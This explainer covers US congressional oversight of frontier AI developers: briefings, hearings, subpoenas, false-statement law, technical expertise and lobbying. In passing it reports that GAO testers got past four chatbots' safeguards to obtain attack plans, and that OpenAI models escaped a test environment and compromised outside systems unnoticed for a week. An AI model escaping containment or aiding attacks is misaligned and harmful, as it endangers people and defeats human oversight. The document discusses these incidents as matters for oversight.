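# Congressional oversight of frontier AI developers: closed briefings, live demonstrations and hearings

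## What powers does Congress have to get information from an AI company?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Congressional oversight of them is the effort by committees and members of the US Congress to learn what these models can do and what the companies know about the risks. The companies hold most of the evidence about their own models because they run the tests, keep the logs and see each model before anyone outside does. Most lawmakers have neither the access nor the training to check what a company tells them, so how useful an answer is depends largely on how Congress asked for it and what happens to a company that answers badly.

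AI models' hacking ability has made Congress's need for information from AI companies urgent. An offensive-capable model can find and exploit software flaws well enough to carry out or greatly speed up a cyberattack. The most valuable flaws for an attacker are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos"), on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Congress has asked about models of this kind in phone calls, private meetings, letters and public hearings. The legal force of these requests ranges from none to a possible jail term.

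### From a phone call to a contempt vote

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and aides, describes informal staff contacts and voluntary briefings as the larger and less visible part of congressional investigations.

Congress's weakest option is to have an aide call the company and ask. A closed briefing is stronger. It is a private, usually voluntary meeting at which a company or agency informs members or staff, normally without an oath or a published record. The company decides whom to send and what to show, which is one reason AI companies tend to prefer private sessions.

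A classified briefing is a closed briefing on secret information. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, because the executive branch presumes that elected officials are trustworthy, but they do need a reason to know the particular secret, and the executive branch claims the final say on whether they have one. Aides need a clearance. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company cannot classify its own test results to keep them from Congress. A classified briefing about a commercial model will usually involve an agency that has its own information.

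A roundtable is an informal committee discussion with invited guests, open or closed. Any member may also write to any company, but who sends the letter matters more than what it says. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, sent OpenAI and Anthropic 23 numbered questions with a two-week deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, noted that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. A committee chair may ask the same questions in a letter, but can often take action if the company doesn't answer.

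A hearing is a formal committee session, usually public, with witnesses and a record. Committees often put witnesses under oath, though many leave that decision to the chair. A House committee needs two members present to take testimony, while a Senate committee can do so with one. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine anyone or to offer their own evidence.

A private session with a full transcript can work better for getting detailed facts. In a transcribed interview, the witness appears voluntarily and is normally not under oath. A deposition is taken under oath, and a committee can compel it. In the 119th Congress (2025–26), every standing House committee except Rules may take depositions, but only some Senate committees may, including Commerce and Homeland Security. Under the House procedures, committee lawyers can question a witness without any member in the room, and the majority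 and minority get equal time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that witnesses may speak more candidly in private than in public. The House Oversight Committee keeps out observers and lawyers for anyone other than the witness, so an AI company's engineer with a personal lawyer could testify without the company's lawyers listening.

The last two tools have legal force of their own. A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents, and contempt is the penalty for defying it.

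| Instrument | Can Congress compel a response? | Oath | Record | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff call | No | No | Private notes at most | Aides and company staff |
| Closed briefing | No | Normally no | Normally none in public | Invited members or staff |
| Classified briefing | Not by the invitation alone | Normally no | Secret, if any | Members and cleared staff with a need to know |
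| Roundtable | No | Normally no | Varies; often none if closed | Members and invited guests, sometimes the public |
| Letter from the minority | No | No | The letter and any reply | Nobody; it is an exchange in writing |
| Letter from a chair | Not by itself, but a subpoena may follow | No | The letter and any reply | Nobody; it is an exchange in writing |
| Public hearing | Yes, with a subpoena | Often | Transcript, usually video | Anyone |
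| Transcribed interview | No | Normally no | Full transcript, at first private | Staff, members, the witness and counsel |
| Deposition | Yes, with a subpoena | Yes | Full transcript or recording, at first private | Staff, members, the witness and personal counsel |
| Subpoena | Yes | For depositions, and often for hearings | The order, plus the documents or testimony | Depends on the session it orders |
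| Contempt | It punishes refusal, or leads to a court order | Not applicable | Committee report and chamber vote | The full House or Senate decides |

### What the majority controls

Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, schedule hearings and control most subpoenas. Nearly all House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member, the committee's senior minority-party member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do so without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate chairs must get that consent or take the matter to the committee.

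The minority has some tools of its own. When the majority holds a hearing in the House, minority members can insist on calling their own witnesses. Senators can delay legislation to press for a response. Under 5 U.S.C. 2954, seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, can request information that an executive agency "shall" provide. The statute covers only agencies, so at best it could reach what a government tester has learned about a company's model. Since 2023 the House has also required the committee's chair to be one of the seven, which makes the statute much less useful to the minority there. Whether members could enforce such a request in court remains unsettled.

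### Where the power to compel comes from, and where it stops

The Supreme Court has held that Congress's power to make laws includes the power to investigate, although the Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating why the Attorney General had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, and it sought testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court blocked the demand because it concluded that the Senate was really putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because Congress could legislate about the Justice Department and the testimony would help it do so. The Court also gave a practical reason for compelling testimony, that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete", which fits AI companies rather well.

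The resulting test requires only that a committee investigate a subject on which Congress could legislate. The committee does not need a bill or, under *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an inquiry with a predictable result. How companies test and release models with offensive capabilities easily meets the test.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits these powers in one way. The Court overturned a witness's contempt conviction on due-process grounds, holding that if a witness objects, a committee must make clear what it is investigating and how its questions relate to that subject. The Court added that Congress has no general power to expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. Under *Watkins*, a committee could ask an AI executive about test results if it explained how they related to its investigation, but questions about the executive's divorce would be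 open to challenge.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) arose when House committees subpoenaed the President's personal financial records from his banks and accounting firm. The Court told judges to take special care with such demands and to consider whether Congress really needs the President's papers, how broad the request is, what evidence supports the legislative purpose, and how heavy the burden is. The Congressional Research Service reads these considerations as specific to presidential records, so courts would probably apply the older test, which defers more to Congress, to a subpoena of an AI company. *Mazars* also repeated a limit that applies to all congressional subpoenas, which is that Congress may not use them to enforce the law or to try someone for wrongdoing. Congress can investigate a security failure to write a rule about security, and evidence of other motives will not normally invalidate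 an otherwise proper inquiry.

Committees must also stay within their jurisdiction and follow their own rules. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court threw out a witness's contempt conviction because the committee had not properly considered his request to testify in private. The committee's rules required it to consider whether public questioning would endanger national security or unjustly injure a reputation. An executive who refuses to describe an unfixed flaw on live television could make a similar argument if the committee has a similar rule. Winning that argument would get the executive a closed session, where the committee could still ask the question.

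Constitutional rights protect a company less than they protect its staff. A corporation cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, but an executive can. If an executive does so, Congress may seek a court order that compels the testimony and bars prosecutors from using it against the executive. Subpoenas are also hard to challenge as too broad. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a demand for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on the specified subject.

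### Trade secrets

The most likely objection from an AI company is trade secrecy, since details of training methods, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and security tests are commercially valuable. Trade secrecy is generally not a legal ground for refusing a valid subpoena. Companies and agencies sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act, but that law forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing confidential business information without authority, and the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in its history to suggest that lawmakers meant it to bind Congress. Federal courts have held more broadly that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving documents to a committee does not count as publishing them.

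In practice, committees often negotiate with companies, and may accept redactions or read sensitive papers without keeping copies. If a company has promised confidentiality to a customer or an outside tester, a committee can issue a "friendly subpoena", which gives a willing company legal cover to hand the material over. Sharing a description of an unfixed flaw is still a risk, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause blocks most lawsuits over how committees conduct their work. The company depends largely on the committee's rules and judgment to keep the description confidential.

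It is less clear whether a company can use attorney-client privilege to withhold information from Congress. Congress has long held that a committee may accept or reject such a claim, because the privilege comes from judge-made law rather than the Constitution. A nonbinding remark in the Supreme Court's *Mazars* opinion suggests that subpoena recipients keep the privilege. The dispute would matter if a company hired a law firm to investigate an AI incident and then declined to share the findings.

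### False answers, and answers that leave things out

A witness commits perjury under 18 U.S.C. 1621 by wilfully making a false statement about something material while under oath. At a committee hearing, a quorum must be present when the witness makes the statement. A false statement made only to staff is not perjury unless the committee has the power to take depositions and has formally used it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

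The general false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, also covers statements not made under oath and carries the same ordinary maximum penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the law applies to companies as well as people. A prosecutor must show that the speaker knew the statement was false and knew that making it was unlawful, and that the statement was capable of influencing the decision at hand, even if it deceived no one.

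Section 1001 covers only some statements to Congress, though. A 1995 Supreme Court decision, *Hubbard v. United States*, had cast doubt on whether it covered Congress at all. Congress restored the coverage in the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, but only for administrative matters and for "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress and in line with its rules. The House Judiciary Committee argued for a limit in its report *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), because people might stop telling Congress things if they could be prosecuted over every letter and unsworn remark. (The House's own draft covered a "duly authorized investigation"; the final wording, which includes "review", looks wider.) In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the limit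 and held that the law did not cover a false statement to a Capitol Police officer that was unrelated to Congress's investigative work.

Whether section 1001 covers an unsworn briefing depends on why the briefing took place. A knowing lie is very likely a crime if committee staff are questioning the company as part of an investigation into, for example, AI-assisted hacking, but probably not if the company is giving a general educational session to a few members' offices. Many meetings could fall between these two cases, and the word "review" is loose enough that their status could be argued either way. A chair who wants to settle the matter can state in the invitation that the briefing is part of a committee investigation.

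Withholding information is harder to punish than lying. Section 1001 also forbids concealment, but only where the person had a legal duty to disclose, and a voluntary briefing does not ordinarily create one. The obstruction law, 18 U.S.C. 1505, goes further and forbids anyone to "corruptly" obstruct an inquiry by either chamber or a committee. This includes making misleading statements and withholding information, but only if the person acted with an improper purpose, which can be hard to prove. A committee can only refer these crimes to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

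### What happens when a company refuses

A company that objects to a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and then raise its objections. AI developers might well use an exception to this rule. If a committee demands a developer's records from a third party, such as a cloud provider or an outside testing firm, the developer may sue to stop that party from complying.

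Congress's best-known response to a refusal is criminal contempt. *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (U.S. Code, 2024), section 192 of title 2, makes it a misdemeanour for a summoned witness to wilfully fail to comply with the summons or to refuse to answer a pertinent question. FindLaw's *2 U.S.C. § 192* (2024) lists the section's penalties as a fine of $100 to $1,000 and one to twelve months in jail, though general federal sentencing law now permits larger fines. The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber normally votes, and the presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. The law describes bringing the case before a grand jury as the prosecutor's duty, but the Justice Department has repeatedly claimed that it can choose whether to do so. Even if the witness is convicted, Congress may not get the documents.

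A civil suit is a better way to get information. A judge orders the company to comply, and further defiance becomes contempt of court. The Senate can sue under a statute, 28 U.S.C. 1365, which it has used against business executives. In 2016 it authorised a suit against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the advertising site Backpage, and the court rejected his First Amendment defence. The House has no such statute. Its suit for the testimony of Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, produced three appeals-court opinions in 2020 and ended with a closed-door interview after a settlement in May 2021. The case confirmed that House committees have standing to sue, at least in Washington's federal courts, but left open whether they have a cause of action. A delay that long would help an AI company almost as much as winning, since the model in question would be long out of date.

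Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness and hold them until they cooperate, a power called inherent contempt. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

Politics can stop a contempt case well before it reaches a prosecutor. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unbroadcast film from CBS, and the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused on free-press grounds. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 to 13, but the House sent the matter back to committee and CBS kept its film. The threat of contempt can also get Congress the documents it wants. During an inquiry into the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, disputed documents arrived on the day the House had scheduled its contempt vote.

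### One question, asked four ways

Suppose a developer has tested an unreleased model on tasks that require it to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability. The model succeeded in 3 of 200 runs with its normal safeguards on, and in 60 of 200 with them off. (The numbers are invented.) Congress asks how often the model succeeded, and the company replies, "In testing with our standard safeguards, 3 times in 200." That answer is accurate but leaves out the more alarming result.

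This answer carries almost no legal risk in a staff briefing. It isn't perjury because the representative isn't under oath, and the company hasn't lied and probably had no duty to volunteer the rest. If an aide then asks "Were those all the tests?" and the representative says yes, knowing that is false, section 1001 can apply, provided the briefing was part of an investigation or review. Without a transcript, a prosecutor would have to prove what was said from people's notes and memories.

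A letter from minority members at least gets the company's answer in writing. The company can ignore the letter without penalty, so it faces little legal risk if it replies but leaves out half the results. It is arguable whether a minority member's own inquiry counts as an "investigation or review", so even an outright lie would be harder to prosecute than one told to a chair. The larger risk is political, because the members who sent the letter keep the reply and may chair the committee after an election.

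When a chair asks the same question as part of a committee investigation, section 1001 clearly covers a false reply. Our half-true reply is still not a false statement in the ordinary sense, but if the company's emails showed that it chose those words to mislead the committee, prosecutors could consider obstruction. The chair can also demand the full test records. A House chair can usually do so alone, but most Senate chairs would need the support of the ranking member or the committee.

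A subpoena for "all records of tests of this model's ability to exploit software flaws, with or without safeguards" gives the company a legal duty to produce both sets of results. If it deliberately hands over only the results with safeguards, it risks contempt and obstruction charges. The subpoena arguably also creates the duty to disclose that a concealment charge requires. A subpoena for live testimony would be weaker on this point. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury, and it expected the questioner to notice the gap and ask again. Someone on the committee therefore has to know that AI companies test models with the safeguards off.

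## Where does Congress get its technical expertise?

Few members of Congress could spot a gap like that without help, and some openly doubt that Congress is ready for AI. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called Congress "very slow moving" and "usually reactive and not proactive" in a June 2026 interview, according to the committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, was more pessimistic at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April, saying "I don't have faith in this institution" to put common-sense guardrails in place.

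That roundtable also shows how thinly members have to spread their attention. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that they asked about fake pornography, energy use, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse orders on moral grounds. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". The worry is fair, but no witness could answer it with a fact that the subcommittee could later check.

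Most members of Congress depend on staff for technical expertise. One exception is Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is a doctoral student in AI at George Mason University, according to the podcast Practical AI. Noveck (2025) argued in written testimony to Congress that it lacks the staff, time and analytical capacity to do its constitutional job. She added that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, had moved complex regulatory work from agency specialists to congressional offices that were already overstretched.

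### The office Congress closed

Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees too often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its funding. Much the same complaint could be made today about advice from AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, describes how the OTA worked.

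A committee chair could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), either on their own initiative or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. OTA's staff defined the question, hired contractors and consulted outside experts. The assessment set out policy options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Executive agencies had to give OTA information when it asked.

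The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. For most of its last decade, the law capped its permanent staff at 143. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. That year the new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government, ended OTA's funding.

The main argument for closing OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, the House Republican in charge of the relevant spending bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other congressional agencies could do the same work. A proposal to cut 50 of its 190 jobs and move the rest to the Congressional Research Service failed. Critics had also complained for years that reports arrived after Congress had made its decision. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop recalled that studies could take 18 months or more.

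Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, mostly because of its work on President Reagan's proposed missile shield. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the project. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director had backed OTA's study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said that OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. But Heritage also praised OTA's independence and quality control in the same paper. Anyone who assesses frontier AI for Congress should expect similar accusations of bias, since a finding that a model is or isn't dangerous will help one side of a political dispute.

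### What Congress uses now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over much of OTA's role. It began with a $500,000 pilot study of biometrics for border security in 2002 and had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

GAO as a whole is shrinking. In fiscal year 2026 it had $811.9 million and the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. It requested $860.1 million for 2027, which would still mean cutting 143 positions. In May 2026, House appropriators approved a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). That $200 million cut is about nine times OTA's last full budget, without adjusting for inflation. It may not happen, because the House also proposed deep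 GAO cuts in 2025 and Senate appropriators left them out of their own bill, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, which provide much of what Congress knows about its own investigative powers. Its analysts explain and summarise information, but they don't test AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* lists 543 employees and a budget of $125 million for the service in 2019. The service requested $144.6 million for 2026, according to IFPTE, a union that lobbied for the money.

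Fellowships place scientists in congressional offices temporarily. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes advising Senator Mark Kelly in 2023–24, after nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. A fellow with this background can tell a senator when an answer makes no sense, but Wagstaff had left well before Anthropic announced Mythos. Committee staff stay longer and do much of the questioning, but they must also cover everything else in the committee's jurisdiction.

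### An independent test, with limits

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested frontier AI products from four companies, and it published the results in November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the test as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee. It gave her, a member of the minority, independent evidence about the products without a subpoena.

GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance with all four, such as refusals or account suspensions, but got usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Outside experts told GAO that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid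 attack would have an effect. The developers didn't know about the tests while they were under way, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so they couldn't choose what GAO saw.

GAO did this without an OTA, which supports the argument that Congress doesn't need one. But the method works only on products the public can use, so it would have missed Mythos while Anthropic was restricting access. It was also slow by industry standards. By the time GAO published, Google could object that the tests covered earlier models, and OpenAI had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals.

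### Should Congress revive OTA?

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). To reopen the office, it would only need to fund it and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 spending bill, but the final law left the money out. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office*, a 2024 paper from Harvard's Ash Center, argued that Congress was ready to rebuild some technical capacity of its own.

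OTA's old statute would be useful for overseeing AI companies. The board's subpoena power would apply to a developer's test records, and because its voting seats are evenly split between the parties, neither could normally use it alone. Agencies that test models would have to share information on request. OTA's practice of offering options without picking one would also suit members who want to know what a policy would do but don't want an agency to tell them how to vote.

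Opponents of reviving OTA point first to GAO. In an article posted by the Office of Rep. Casten (2019), Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican who was in Congress when OTA closed, said many in his party had seen it as duplicative and no longer unbiased. OTA's defenders replied in the same article that its bipartisan board had built enough support to nearly save it. A study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser's office. The study didn't evaluate bringing OTA back, so it can't settle whether Congress should do so.

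Speed is a more serious problem. An 18-month OTA study started on the day Anthropic announced Mythos would finish in October 2027. OTA also gave briefings and wrote short memoranda, and a new version could do more of that. The statute also forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities. Whether a few rented servers count is debatable, but on a strict reading OTA would have to pay someone else to test a model.

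A revived OTA would probably help most with long-running questions, such as how government should test models or who should pay when one causes damage. It would help less with a model released last month. To assess new models, Congress would do better to protect GAO's budget and hire more people who can understand a test report.

### Lobbying as free labour

Companies willingly supply the expertise that Congress lacks. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered a theory of why in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), arguing that lobbyists mostly help their allies in Congress do more of what those allies already want to do. Older theories treated lobbying as persuasion or a trade of donations for votes, and neither explains very well why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them.

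In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time, staff and information to divide among them. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 80 on hospitals and 20 on AI (the numbers are invented). A company then provides analysis and draft bill text on AI that would have taken the office another 20 hours. The legislator can now get twice as much done on AI without taking any time from hospitals. The company's help increases how much she can do on its issue without changing her opinions. The model therefore predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on allies, especially busy ones on the relevant committees.

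Part of this fits AI companies well. After Anthropic showed Garbarino's committee what Mythos could do, he said that the government needed access to such models to fix its systems before an attack. Anthropic sells access to models. A chair who wants better cyber defences and a company with a product for finding flaws share a goal, and the company can save the committee a lot of work without either having to deceive the other.

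The theory fits oversight much less well, because a subsidy helps with a shared goal, and a company doesn't fully share a committee's goal of finding out what the company did wrong. Anthropic may gladly help a committee understand how AI can defend a power plant, but it has less reason to help the committee find weaknesses in Anthropic's own testing. Even if everything a company says is true, free help on some topics can draw a committee's limited attention away from others, though Garbarino did also call for testing and guardrails. Briefings can also persuade members. Garbarino said that anyone who watched the demonstration would see the need to act soon, which sounds more like changing minds than helping allies.

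Public records don't show how much of each happens. Federal lobbying reports list the topics and the chambers or agencies that a company contacted, but not the individual members, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether Anthropic's lobbyists spent the summer meeting allies or sceptics.

### How much the companies spend

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, up 23% from the first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million of that. In the third quarter, the latest available, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a combined increase of about 15% from the second quarter. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $2.15 million.

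Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two companies use the lobbying law's. Comparisons between Nvidia and the AI developers are therefore rough.

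The older technology companies still spend more. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta's $5.9 million was the most of any large technology company that quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter. That is more than one for every two members of Congress and more than twice the number of analysts GAO planned for its science team, although many of the lobbyists work on issues like tax and trade.

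OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and AI safety oversight as lobbying topics, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI was lobbying on how government should check models like its own while members of Congress were asking how its models had broken into another company's systems. That doesn't make its advice wrong, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more regulation, but a committee should also seek advice from someone other than the company.

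### Is AI really too hard for Congress?

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the industry benefits when people say lawmakers don't understand AI. In 2023, after a friendly Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, she said executives such as Google's former chief Eric Schmidt were promoting the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress. She called this "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected officials to the companies that benefit.

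Members of Congress can ask many of the most useful questions without technical training. In August 2026 two House subcommittee leaders, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing after its models escaped a test environment and compromised outside systems. They wanted to know why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* covered a September letter in which ten House members pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware of the hack for roughly a week. A member who has questioned a bank about fraud can ask who was watching, when the first warning came, who had switched off which safeguards, and who approved it. The answers are names, dates and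 documents, so a vague reply is easy to recognise.

Judging whether a test measures what it is meant to measure takes more training. GAO's covert test is a good example because it looks simple. Anthropic questioned whether the results showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. To find out, GAO would have needed a comparison group that attempted the same tasks with a search engine and no chatbot. GAO agreed that this would be useful but said it was outside the study's scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators had added. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the chatbots. The test shows that skilled people could get past all four chatbots' safeguards, but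 it didn't measure how much more dangerous the chatbots made those people.

A member of Congress who read only the headlines would probably miss that distinction, and so might a capable lawyer on the committee staff. But anyone can ask "What did you compare it with?" once someone has explained why the question matters. Members don't all need to be AI experts, but each committee that questions these companies needs a few people who can read the test report the night before and write down what to ask, and who don't work for the company that ran the test.

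## Why do AI companies brief Congress behind closed doors?

In 2023 the Senate tried to fill its gaps in expertise by inviting the people who build AI to talk in private. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat then serving as majority leader, thought ordinary hearings, built around senators' questions, would not suit such a complicated subject. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat. Between September and December, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine of these sessions, called AI Insight Forums.

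### The AI Insight Forums

The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. About 60% of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing (Jalonick and O'Brien 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). The organisers invited all 100 senators but kept out the press and the public. More than 65 senators came, but the rules barred them from asking questions.

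Senators from both parties objected. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but complained that senators were sitting there without asking questions, and said she couldn't see why the press had to stay outside. Schumer's defence was that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*).

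Some of the discussion still became public. Schumer's office released his opening remarks, executives talked to reporters, and an anonymous attendee described broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Schumer said every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should regulate AI. The extent of their agreement was unclear, because a raised hand could mean support for a licensing agency or for a voluntary standard, and outsiders had no transcript to check.

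The later forums were better in some ways. Senators moderated the discussion, the guest lists included more academics and labour leaders, and the organisers published written statements. But senators' interest faded. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, and five at the ninth, on national security. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests across the nine sessions.

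At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each guest up to thirty seconds to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later told Miller that the people who answered zero coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in the matter. A senator weighing their advice would want to know that, but the public learned of it only because Russell described it to a reporter.

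In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation. The roadmap contained few explicit calls for guardrails, according to *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. IBM's chief executive praised it, but *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that most of the reaction was negative. The privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates issued a rival report and called the forums "opaque" and "industry-driven".

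The closed meetings weren't responsible for everything the critics disliked. The $32 billion figure came from an earlier government commission, and the senators had also heard from unions, civil-rights groups and scientists who wanted strict rules. But without a record of the discussions, outsiders couldn't tell why some advice made it into the roadmap and some didn't. Schumer had hoped to pass bipartisan AI legislation within a year, but Congress passed no broad AI law in that time.

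### From a public hearing to private roundtables

The House Homeland Security Committee first acted publicly. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 targets, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Thirteen days later, the committee wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to testify on 17 December (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Garbarino and two Republican subcommittee chairs signed the letter and sent copies to their Democratic counterparts.

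The committee also wrote to the chief executives of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, and Quantum Xchange, Eddy Zervigon, whose company sells protection against code-breaking quantum computers. All three had until 3 December to reply, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

The chairs made these requests without issuing subpoenas. In the House Homeland Security Committee's press release that day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), they asked more loosely for "representatives from each company". Zervigon came in person, but Amodei and Kurian did not. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president who oversees security engineering, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways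 to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats, Human Trafficking* (2025). Axios reported that largely closed roundtables for company leaders would follow.

On technical questions, Graham may well have been a better witness than Amodei. But a chief executive can explain why the company released a model despite a warning, or promise to hold back the next one, and the head of a testing team usually can't. Under this arrangement, the public could question the specialists while the people who make release decisions spoke to Congress in private.

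One of those leaders, Jack Clark, met committee members from both parties on 18 March 2026 to discuss how rivals can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military uses of Claude. The members discussed the dispute only briefly, according to Thomas (2026).

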